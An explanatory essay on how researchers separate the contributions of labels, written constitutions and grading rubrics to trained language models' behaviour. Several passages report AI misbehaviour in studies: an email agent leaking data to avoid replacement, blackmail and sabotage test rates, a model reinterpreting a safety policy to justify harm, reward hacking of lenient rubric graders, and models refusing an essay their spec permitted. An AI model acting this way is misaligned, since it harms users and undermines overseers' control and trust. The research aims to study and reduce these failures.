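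The gain from correct rewards minus the gain from random rewards doesn't measure the labels' contribution either. For Qwen the difference is 7.7 points, but the two kinds of training changed the model's behaviour differently. With correct rewards, the model first wrote more code, then less as its reasoning in plain language improved. The correct labels may have taught it something that replaced the code-writing habit that random rewards strengthened. If so, the gain from correct rewards isn't the random-reward gain plus a separate contribution from the labels.

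At the end of pretraining, OLMo-2 gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. The content of the rewards clearly mattered, but this doesn't prove that correct rewards taught arithmetic. They may have strengthened a weak existing ability that random rewards rarely reinforced. The result also depends heavily on the checkpoint. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

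Even when rewards are random, people still contribute to training in other ways. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Over 32 runs, a checkpoint that started at 20.5% accuracy on real problems reached as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. Whoever wrote the instruction had therefore supplied something the training needed, even though there was no problem to solve.

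### Learning from a weaker teacher

Some experiments use partly correct labels instead of fully correct or random ones. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. If the strong model ends up better than the weaker one, it can't have got all of its competence by copying the labels. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, using a method that encouraged confident predictions, and GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

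The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the same strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 67%.

The recovered share also needs a negative control. Suppose the strong model scores 75% after training on shuffled labels. Then 15 of the 20 points did not depend on the teacher's individual judgements, and a recovered share of 67% mostly measures what the strong model could already do. The Qwen results show the same problem. With the untrained model's score in place of the teacher's, majority-vote labels recovered 93% of the gap, but coin tosses recovered 74%.

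Newer work on faulty rewards helps to explain when a student can outgrow its labels. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies and conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted. Clean rewards took it to 75.85%, so the faulty ones produced 95% of the gain. With half of the questions inverted, the model learned nothing. In that experiment, then, the slight majority of correct rewards did matter. (Much of the rise may still have been a matter of format, because the same untrained model scored 41.6% in the set-up of Shao and colleagues.)

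A teacher's consistent mistakes can be more damaging than random errors because they give the student a pattern to learn. In another study from the survey, training entirely on the model's own wrong answers lowered its final MATH-500 score by 9 points. Yet 16.4% of those supposedly wrong labels turned out to be right, so the labels in a control are worth checking as carefully as an answer key. Errors a model can learn to exploit are a particular danger when rewards are computed from rubrics.

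### Success within *k* attempts

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with correct rewards adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The usual test is pass@*k*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a question on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

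Imagine a test of 100 questions. Before training, a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 60 questions on any one attempt and no chance of solving the other 40.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 60% |
| After training raises the 10% chance to 90% | 54% | 60% |
| After training also gives it a 50% chance on 20 of the other questions | 64% | 80% |

The first kind of training makes the model nine times as accurate on a single attempt without enlarging the set of questions it can solve. Only the second kind raises pass@128.

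In practice the distinction is less clear. If the untrained model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, there is an 88% chance that 128 attempts will all fail, and the skill will look new when training makes it common. Guessing causes the opposite error, making a new skill look like an existing one. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guesses almost always include the right answer within 128 attempts, so pass@128 can barely rise with training.

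*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) argues that the two sides used different kinds of tasks. Studies that found no gain in pass@128 used ordinary mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining already covers well, while those that found large gains used artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

To test this, they trained small models from scratch on generated word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if its reasoning steps were also right, which largely rules out lucky guesses. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems in the 2 to 10 range but not pass@128. When they instead used problems with 11 to 14 operations for reinforcement learning, which the model could only sometimes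 solve, pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42 points.

Some earlier exposure was still necessary. The researchers also tried moving the same arithmetic to a new setting, such as from a zoo to a school. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over when 0.1% or less of the pretraining data came from the new setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting had only two. Here reinforcement learning taught the model to combine steps it already knew into longer solutions. The models had only 100 million parameters, so the thresholds may differ for larger ones.

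Evidence from 2026 also suggests that the outcome depends on what the model has already learned. Mao and colleagues compared two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. The 8.5% result counts against the idea that such training can build the skill from nothing. The 55% result could mean that training taught the skill or brought out an existing one, because the study doesn't report success within *k* attempts.

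A higher score on a reasoning task doesn't show that the model's reasoning improved. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks and cut its written reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. On 19 tasks, the reasoning had less influence on the answer after training than before. Where the reasoning ended up with almost no influence and was also too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better. Reasoning reliably became more influential only on tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. An investigator who wants to credit training with better reasoning should therefore also train a copy to answer without written reasoning, as a second control.

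## Finding what a written constitution contributes

The experiments with random rewards kept the questions but made the labels uninformative. A written constitution needs a different comparison, because people write only the principles and a model uses them to produce hundreds of thousands of answers and labels. Each answer or label depends on both the wording of the principles and how the model already understood those words, so an investigator has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

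### From 16 principles to 182,831 labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced constitutional training in *Constitutional AI*. They worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wanted an assistant that would turn down harmful requests and explain why. They used no human labels for harmfulness. The method has five steps:

1. A model already trained to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer.
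2. The software draws one of 16 principles at random. The model criticises its answer under that principle and then rewrites it. This happens four times per prompt, with a new draw each time.
3. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model compares them under a principle drawn from another set of 16.
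5. These comparisons, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a preference model, whose scores serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning.

In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first answer recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The model is then given a principle instructing it to look for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in that answer. It writes a critique saying that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal, then revises the answer to advise strongly against it and warn of legal trouble. Fine-tuning uses the prompt and the revision, but not the principle or the critique.

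For the preference label, suppose the fine-tuned model writes two new answers to the same request. Answer A is a bare refusal, and answer B refuses and suggests asking the neighbour for guest access. The feedback model receives both answers and a principle about which one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers then read the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. If these are 0.12 and 0.48 (invented figures), dividing each by their sum gives a label of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

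The principle in this example doesn't mention wifi or privacy. A person supplied the question of whether the answer was harmful, and the model supplied the reason. The whole process divides in a similar way:

| Step | What people supplied | What a model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 42,496 prompts | 140,335 more prompts |
| First answer | Labels that had trained the model to be helpful | The answer |
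| Critique and revision | 16 principles and a few worked examples | What is wrong with this answer, and a better one |
| Fine-tuning | 135,296 prompts asking for ordinary help | About 731,000 revisions, plus the helpful answers |
| Preference labels | 16 more principles and a few examples | 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness |
| Preference model | 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness | The scores used in reinforcement learning |

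Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human labels for harmfulness. The two assistants differed in the standard behind their labels as well as in who applied it, so the comparison is not a clean swap test. The people who labelled the older data had picked the less harmful answer, which tended to reward curt refusals. The people who judged the final comparison had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply. Part of the constitution's advantage may therefore come from the new standard, which human labellers could also have applied. To isolate the effect of who labelled, people would have to relabel the same pairs under the same 16 principles.

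### Changing the number and scope of the principles

Bai and colleagues also varied how many principles the model could draw from when revising its answers, and found no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were. They expected more principles to produce more varied answers, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but didn't measure this.

The content of the principles may still have made a difference. With four draws from 16, any one principle comes up at least once for only 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%, of prompts. Many of the 16 were near-paraphrases of each other, so removing one could have had little effect. A general harmlessness score also wouldn't reveal a change in a specific behaviour that only one principle addressed.

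Skipping the critique also made little difference for the largest models, though small models' revisions were less harmful when they criticised the answer first. The largest models' critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. A critique that cites a principle is therefore poor evidence that the principle caused the revision.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduced the constitution to a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest dialogue models generalised from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in, for example, gaining power. Longer lists of principles still gave finer control over particular harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that a principle this general leaves the model to fill in "good for humanity" from its training data. The model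 may then favour whichever views are common there, and developers may struggle to notice this before release.

Principles also differ in how well they predict human choices. *C3AI* (2025) tested which principles would lead a model to pick the same responses as people. Principles about ethics and rights did best and those about neutrality and caution did worst, even though both kinds came mostly from one Anthropic constitution. The paper also cut a list of 58 principles to 15 before training, and argued that the shorter list is easier to repair when a principle performs badly. But a principle that leads a model to pick the same responses as people may still have little effect on a model trained with it, so the two effects need separate tests.

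### Same examples, different text

The cleanest way to test what the text contributes is to give two models the same examples with different explanations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two model specs, which are constitution-like documents, for a model that prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things.

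Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were each trained on machine-written documents discussing a different one of the specifications, and then on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. Since the cheese data was identical, the difference must come from the documents. The documents weren't enough alone, because models trained only on them generalised less well.

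Li and colleagues then used a more serious test. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking confidential data. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and trained two models on it:

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
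| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then examples | 5% | 7% |

How much the documents helped depended on how many examples were available. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many examples to do equally well without the documents. With enough reasoning examples, Qwen3 got close to zero harmful actions with or without them. How much the extra attribute helped in the stairwell lamp example also depended on the number of examples.

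The same study varied how the specification presented five rules. One version had only the rules, a second explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, broke them into many subrules. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions. The bare rules introduced a failure in which the model reinterpreted a safety policy to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. The amount of training data was the same for each version, and changing the text affected both this failure and the model's success in avoiding harmful actions.

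A less clean comparison comes from Anthropic's own training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it advises someone facing an ethical dilemma. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of tests involving blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, compared with 19% for a model trained on data without the rewriting step.

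Those 18 points don't isolate the constitution's effect. Leaving out the step removed a round of editing as well as the text, and an earlier step had already encouraged answers in line with the constitution. The missing control is a rewrite of the same length guided by some other document, or by a plain request for better reasoning. Another result in the study suggests such a control could do well. Training on scenarios close to the test, filtered to keep only good behaviour, lowered the rate from 22% to 15%. When a short paragraph about openness, honesty and established rules guided the answers in that data, the rate fell to about 3%, with no constitution in the prompt.

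### When models disagree about what the text means

Constitutional training has a model interpret the text, so it matters whether different models interpret it alike. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 and had models write over 410,000 requests that set one value against the other. One request was for a paragraph promising a company board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve IT costs.

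Twelve models answered, and a classifier scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published Model Spec.

Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on about 72% of answers on average, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges, was 0.42. If such models had been labelling training data, switching from one to another would have changed more than a quarter of the labels on the same text, on average.

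One disagreement concerned a parent who wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The answer left both out and contained nothing false. o3 rated it compliant with the Model Spec, while Claude judged that deliberately omitting established theories violated the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. The Spec did not settle whether a true but selective answer counts as accurate.

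Some requests seemed to have no compliant answer. The Model Spec directed models both to assume good intentions and to avoid certain risks, and these instructions could conflict when a question had a legitimate research use. All five OpenAI models failed the check on 9.7% of the requests where their responses differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. When every model fails in a different way, the text may be at fault. These results don't establish that it is, because the five models also differed in size and training, and nobody retrained them on a repaired text.

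Agreement among models can mislead too. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec allowed presenting any point on a spectrum of opinion. That clause can't have caused the refusals, which might come from the clauses on accuracy, from training data unconnected to the document, or both.

### Tracing a behaviour to a clause

Suppose an assistant usually tells people who ask about medicine doses to check with a pharmacist, and its constitution has a clause to that effect. An investigator can find out whether the clause is the cause in four steps:

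1. Find the clause and any others that would produce the same behaviour. Check that the version in question existed when the model trained, and find out whether developers used it to write answers, to rank them, or as training text.
2. Train two copies, one with the clause and one with an unrelated clause of similar length in its place. If training isn't possible, put each version in the prompt of a model that hasn't trained on either.
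3. Test both on cases that the clause names and on similar cases that it doesn't.
4. Run the same tests on a model that had the same training in other respects but never saw the constitution.

With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Recommends a pharmacist for questions about doses | Recommends an electrician for questions about house wiring |
|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 50% | 40% |
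| Constitution without the clause | 60% | 48% |
| Full constitution | 90% | 54% |

The clause adds 30 points on medicine and 6 on wiring, so the model has mostly learned a narrow rule, with a slight tendency to apply it elsewhere. The rest of the constitution adds 10 points on medicine and 8 on wiring. More than half of the behaviour on medicine would have been there without any constitution, but a reader who saw only the clause and the 90% result would have credited the clause with all of it.

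Overlapping clauses cause the same problem as overlapping layers in Lenz's ablation. If a second clause recommends expert advice on all health matters, removing only one of the two may change nothing. The investigator should also remove both, and try reversing the clause, since the reversed clause would conflict with the others.

Few people can do this for a large commercial model. A constitution with a hundred clauses would require at least a hundred training runs, and outsiders usually have neither the data nor the computing power. Other methods take less computing, but each misses something.

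Prompting needs the fewest resources. It measures how well a model follows an instruction in its prompt, which may differ from what the model does after training on thousands of examples. Prompting also fails on a model that has already trained on the constitution, because deleting a clause from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

A small model can go through the full training but may respond to it differently from a large one. In Kundu's experiment it was the largest models that generalised from one principle, and in Bai's the critiques mattered mainly for small models.

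Another option is to label a few thousand answer pairs twice, once using the constitution with the clause and once without it, and count how many choices change. This measures the clause's effect on the labels without training a model. If almost none change, the clause can't have done much through the labels, unless the changes are concentrated in a rare kind of request, which would need a separate sample. Relabelling can't show how training would amplify or dilute the changes, and it misses any effect of training on the constitution itself.

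Fine-tuning an existing model further comes closer to the real process, and most of the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues work this way. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which is some evidence that such short experiments are informative. But they start either from a model that already has safety training or from a base model that then gets much shorter training than a commercial product does.

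### Three company documents

Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, has the best-documented connection to training. The company states in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) that the content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to generate training data and rank responses. Even here, the human contribution is hard to separate from the models', because several Claude models are listed as authors.

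There was outside evidence that the constitution was used in training before it was published. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that wasn't in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Askell confirmed that the document was part of training. The recitation shows that the model was exposed to the text, but not that the text influenced its behaviour.

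Kutasov and colleagues compared experimental models to look for the constitution's influence, and found that those that recalled it better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. This counts against pure memorisation, but the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, which could have improved all three scores separately. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained in Opus 4.5, so a model can know what the constitution requires of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

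Publication of the constitution makes the fourth step of the procedure harder. Anthropic released the text for anyone to use, so later models from any company may have been pretrained on it. A control model should therefore predate the document's online publication.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised by five values. They ask a model to be faithful to what people intend, to keep harm to a minimum, to be honest and transparent, to respect people's agency, and to show care. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the revision and was exploring new ways to train for it. So if a model from that autumn behaves in line with the five values, the new wording is unlikely to be the cause.

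The older wording remains a possible explanation, since Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Only the clauses that changed can help distinguish their effects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists some of these changes, including new guidance on using context and the removal of most detailed rules on style. If future models keep the old style, those rules may not have been maintaining it. Comparing successive releases provides only weak evidence, because much else changes between them.

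Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, is the simplest of the three. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so no model's behaviour can be credited to it, however closely the two match. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft focuses on human control and should guide development from 2027. Until then, anyone with access to Microsoft's current models can test them against each clause and keep the results, which is no longer possible for the other two documents. They can later subtract whatever the models already did from the code's apparent success.

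### Steering or selecting

One view of what a constitution does during training is that the text steers behaviour, and a different text would have produced a different model. The other is that pretraining has already given the model many possible characters, and the text mostly selects one of them.

Several results favour the view that a constitution selects among behaviours a model has already learned. One vague principle was enough to make large models broadly harmless, and the number of principles hardly mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't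 specifically about blackmail. The researchers concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that Tice and colleagues found that training on documents about misbehaving AIs makes a model misbehave more.

The cheese experiment is the best evidence for steering, since only the text differed. But a liking for affordable things and a liking for American things are both familiar from pretraining, so the result is also consistent with each text selecting an existing disposition. To distinguish steering from selection, an investigator could test a disposition that pretraining doesn't supply. They could explain the same cheese preferences by an arbitrary rule, such as preferring things with longer names, and see whether the model applies it to art and transport. If the model applied this rule as readily as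 it applied affordability, selection would be a poor description.

Some company documents already contain rules that a model could not have learned from earlier text. OpenAI's chain of command, for example, ranks instructions from the company, developers and users in case they conflict. A model could learn about authority in general from text written before such products existed, but not this particular ranking. If it applies the ranking correctly to new conflicts, it must have learned it from the document, from data made to fit the document, or from later discussion online. The case for crediting the document with broad honesty or kindness is much weaker, and the most important comparison is with a model that had no constitutional training.

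## Telling apart errors of the rubric, the grader and the trained model

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object. A constitution sets out what matters before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric adapts this to the prompt.

Rubrics let developers train models on open-ended tasks, such as giving medical advice, that have no single correct answer. When a trained model turns out badly, the rubric may have left out something important, the grader applying it may have credited claims that the model's answers never made, or both may be sound and the model still can't meet the criteria. Swap tests can separate these causes.

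### From criteria to a reward

Suppose someone asks a model how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric for that prompt has three (invented) criteria:

- Weight 5: tells the user to cool the burn under running water.
- Weight 3: names at least two signs that the burn needs a doctor.
- Weight −2: includes advice unrelated to burns.

The model's answer recommends running water, names one warning sign and adds a paragraph about insect bites. A grader, usually another language model, decides yes or no for each criterion. One common formula then gives the answer credit for every positive criterion that holds and every negative criterion that doesn't:

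reward = (positive weights that hold + sizes of negative weights that don't hold) / (sizes of all weights)

If the training grader outputs yes for all three, the reward is (5 + 3 + 0) / 10, or 0.8. A stronger grader rejects the criterion with weight 3 because the answer names only one warning sign. The reward falls to (5 + 0 + 0) / 10, or 0.5.

Training then usually uses GRPO, the method from the experiments with random rewards, which scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. If 15 of 16 answers score 0.5 and the burn answer scores 0.8 only because of the grader's mistake, its advantage is about 3.9 standard deviations. The advantage would be just as large if the wrongly credited criterion had weight 1, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. A small grading error can therefore have a large effect when the answers to a prompt would otherwise tie.

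### How physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics

HealthBench is the best-known set of rubrics written by experts. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations, with about 48,000 criteria in all. They gave positive points for things a good answer should contain, such as advice to see a professional for a proper evaluation, and negative points for specific mistakes, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive among the non-hormonal ones. A language model then checks each answer against the physicians' criteria.

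HealthBench subtracts the negative points from the positive points an answer earns, then divides by the total positive points available. The burn answer would get (5 + 3 − 2) / 8, or 0.75, from the lenient grader and (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375, from the strict one. Scores from different formulas are not comparable, even when the rubric and the grader's decisions are the same.

### Changing the grader and keeping the rubric

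*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate these errors. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a machine-written collection.

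In each domain they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Since only the grader differs, any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward comes from grading.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate, which compares the model's answers at two points 25 training steps apart. It takes the criteria that the training grader credits at the later point but not at the earlier one, and gives the share of them, by weight, that all three panel models reject. Suppose the grader newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. The whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, and two of its three members reject the one with weight 2. The rate is 3/10, or 30%, because only unanimous rejections count as exploitation.

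| Training grader | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The whole panel rejected about two thirds of the apparent new gains in medicine that the model had made by the end of training with the weak grader. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader wrongly credited criteria two to four times as often as the strong one, but over the course of training it did so about seven times as often. Checking the grader on ordinary answers can therefore badly underestimate the harm it will do as a source of rewards.

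The rate may also have risen because the model ran out of genuine improvements, which would make mistakes a larger share of the new credits even if they were no more frequent. HealthBench helps test this because it has different rubrics and Mahmoud and colleagues used a different grader for it. The model trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% on HealthBench by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text says a quarter). The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. So the weak grader's model got somewhat worse by the physicians' criteria, though with one training run per setting, chance may account for some of the difference.

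The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members and the training graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgments in each domain, using a score that averages performance on "met" and "not met" criteria. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong training grader about 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. So "grader error" here means disagreement with three models that fairly often disagree with experts.

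### What the graders got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The examples below adapt them to the burn question.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires two warning signs and the answer names one |
| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires a reason for avoiding ice, and the answer says only to avoid ice |
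| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires running water, and the answer says to keep the burn cool |

The proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both graders, in both domains and throughout training. The stronger grader made fewer errors, but of the same kinds. One reason for caution is that GPT-5.4 wrote the explanation for each error after it had already disagreed with the training grader as a panel member.

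The rubric's author is partly to blame when a grader makes this mistake on a compound criterion. Splitting "names two warning signs and explains why they matter" into separate criteria makes it less likely. The grader's instructions also matter. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, has the grader judge each criterion in a separate call so that its judgment of one doesn't influence its judgment of another.

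Even capable graders disagree about criteria that call for judgment. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade research reports from three AI systems, using rubrics written by experienced AI researchers. The graders agreed on 78.5% of judgments, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on roughly 15% of those about listing items or depth. Both ranked the same system first, but its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant with only one of the graders.

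### A check that uses the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested a measure that needs no grader, which they call the self-internalization gap:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Compute how probable the same model finds those answers with the rubric in its instructions, as an average log-probability per token.
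3. Compute the same average without the rubric.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.5, so each token is typically about 0.61 times as likely without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as though it had the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The weak grader's score kept rising until the end or very near it, so it did not indicate that training should stop.

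But the gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it only measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when it has the rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept improving until training ended, even in medicine, where the rubric turned out to have serious omissions.

### Taking the rubric away

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained by the strong grader on medical prompts. The same three frontier models judged the two models' answers, preferring the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric and the original on 78.4% when they didn't. (The paper's table, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%.) Because the same models judged both times, a failure to apply the rubric can't easily explain the reversal.

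The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The criteria may explain this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

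The drop in factual correctness may reflect longer answers, because the rating scale counted errors. One or two wrong claims earned a 5, and three or four earned a 3. An answer almost three times as long will usually contain more wrong claims even if the same proportion of its claims are wrong. The data roughly fit this pattern. When the model met more of a prompt's inclusion criteria, it made more wrong claims, but the proportion of wrong claims didn't change. This suggests that the rubrics encouraged the model to say more, but doesn't show that they made each claim less reliable.

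Physicians put 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics on correctness and avoiding mistakes. When the panel repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, judgments with and without the rubric conflicted in this direction on 33% of the prompts without ties, compared with 70% for the machine-written rubrics. The better balance of the physicians' rubrics may partly explain the difference, but the model had also trained on machine-written rubrics, so it had much less chance to exploit the physicians' rubrics.

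A rubric can also contain plain mistakes. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes two sample rubrics, each with a "pitfall" criterion weighted −1. The medical criterion describes making a mistake (failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast), while the chemistry criterion describes *avoiding* one. A formula that subtracts a point whenever a pitfall criterion is met would punish the good chemistry answer, and one that adds a point would reward the bad medical answer. A stronger grader would apply the faulty criterion more faithfully, which could make the problem worse.

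### Rubric-free judges have biases too

One objection is that judging without a rubric isn't a neutral standard. The judges might dislike long answers, in which case the 78.4% reflects their taste rather than a gap in the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues reply only indirectly. They showed every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the scores, so that a preference for whichever answer came first would cancel out. Their panel consisted of models from three companies, and all three preferred the original, on 68% to 73% of prompts. But Mahmoud and colleagues concede that the panel might share some faults with the graders under study.

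This answers part of the objection, but swapping the order doesn't correct for a dislike of length, and models from different companies can share that dislike. Language models that act as judges more often favor longer answers, which makes their verdict against the trained model more convincing. However, the instructions may have cancelled or reversed that bias, since the judges had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

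In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a more general defence of a similar comparison, in which a stronger grader uses the same rubric as the training grader. They argue that a grader with a fixed bias shifts every score by the same amount, so the bias can't make one curve fall while another rises. This holds for a grader that is always two points too harsh, but not for one that takes off a point per thousand characters, because its scores will fall as the answers get longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out errors that change along with the model.

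The best way to settle the matter would be for physicians to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) did something similar for creative and professional writing in *Writer-R1*. Four experts rated anonymous texts, and their average rating for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.592 before training to 0.741 after it. This confirmed the improvement that four language models had found when they rated the same systems.

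### Does it matter who wrote the rubric?

In the most direct test, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, varying what the grader received, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 other prompts.

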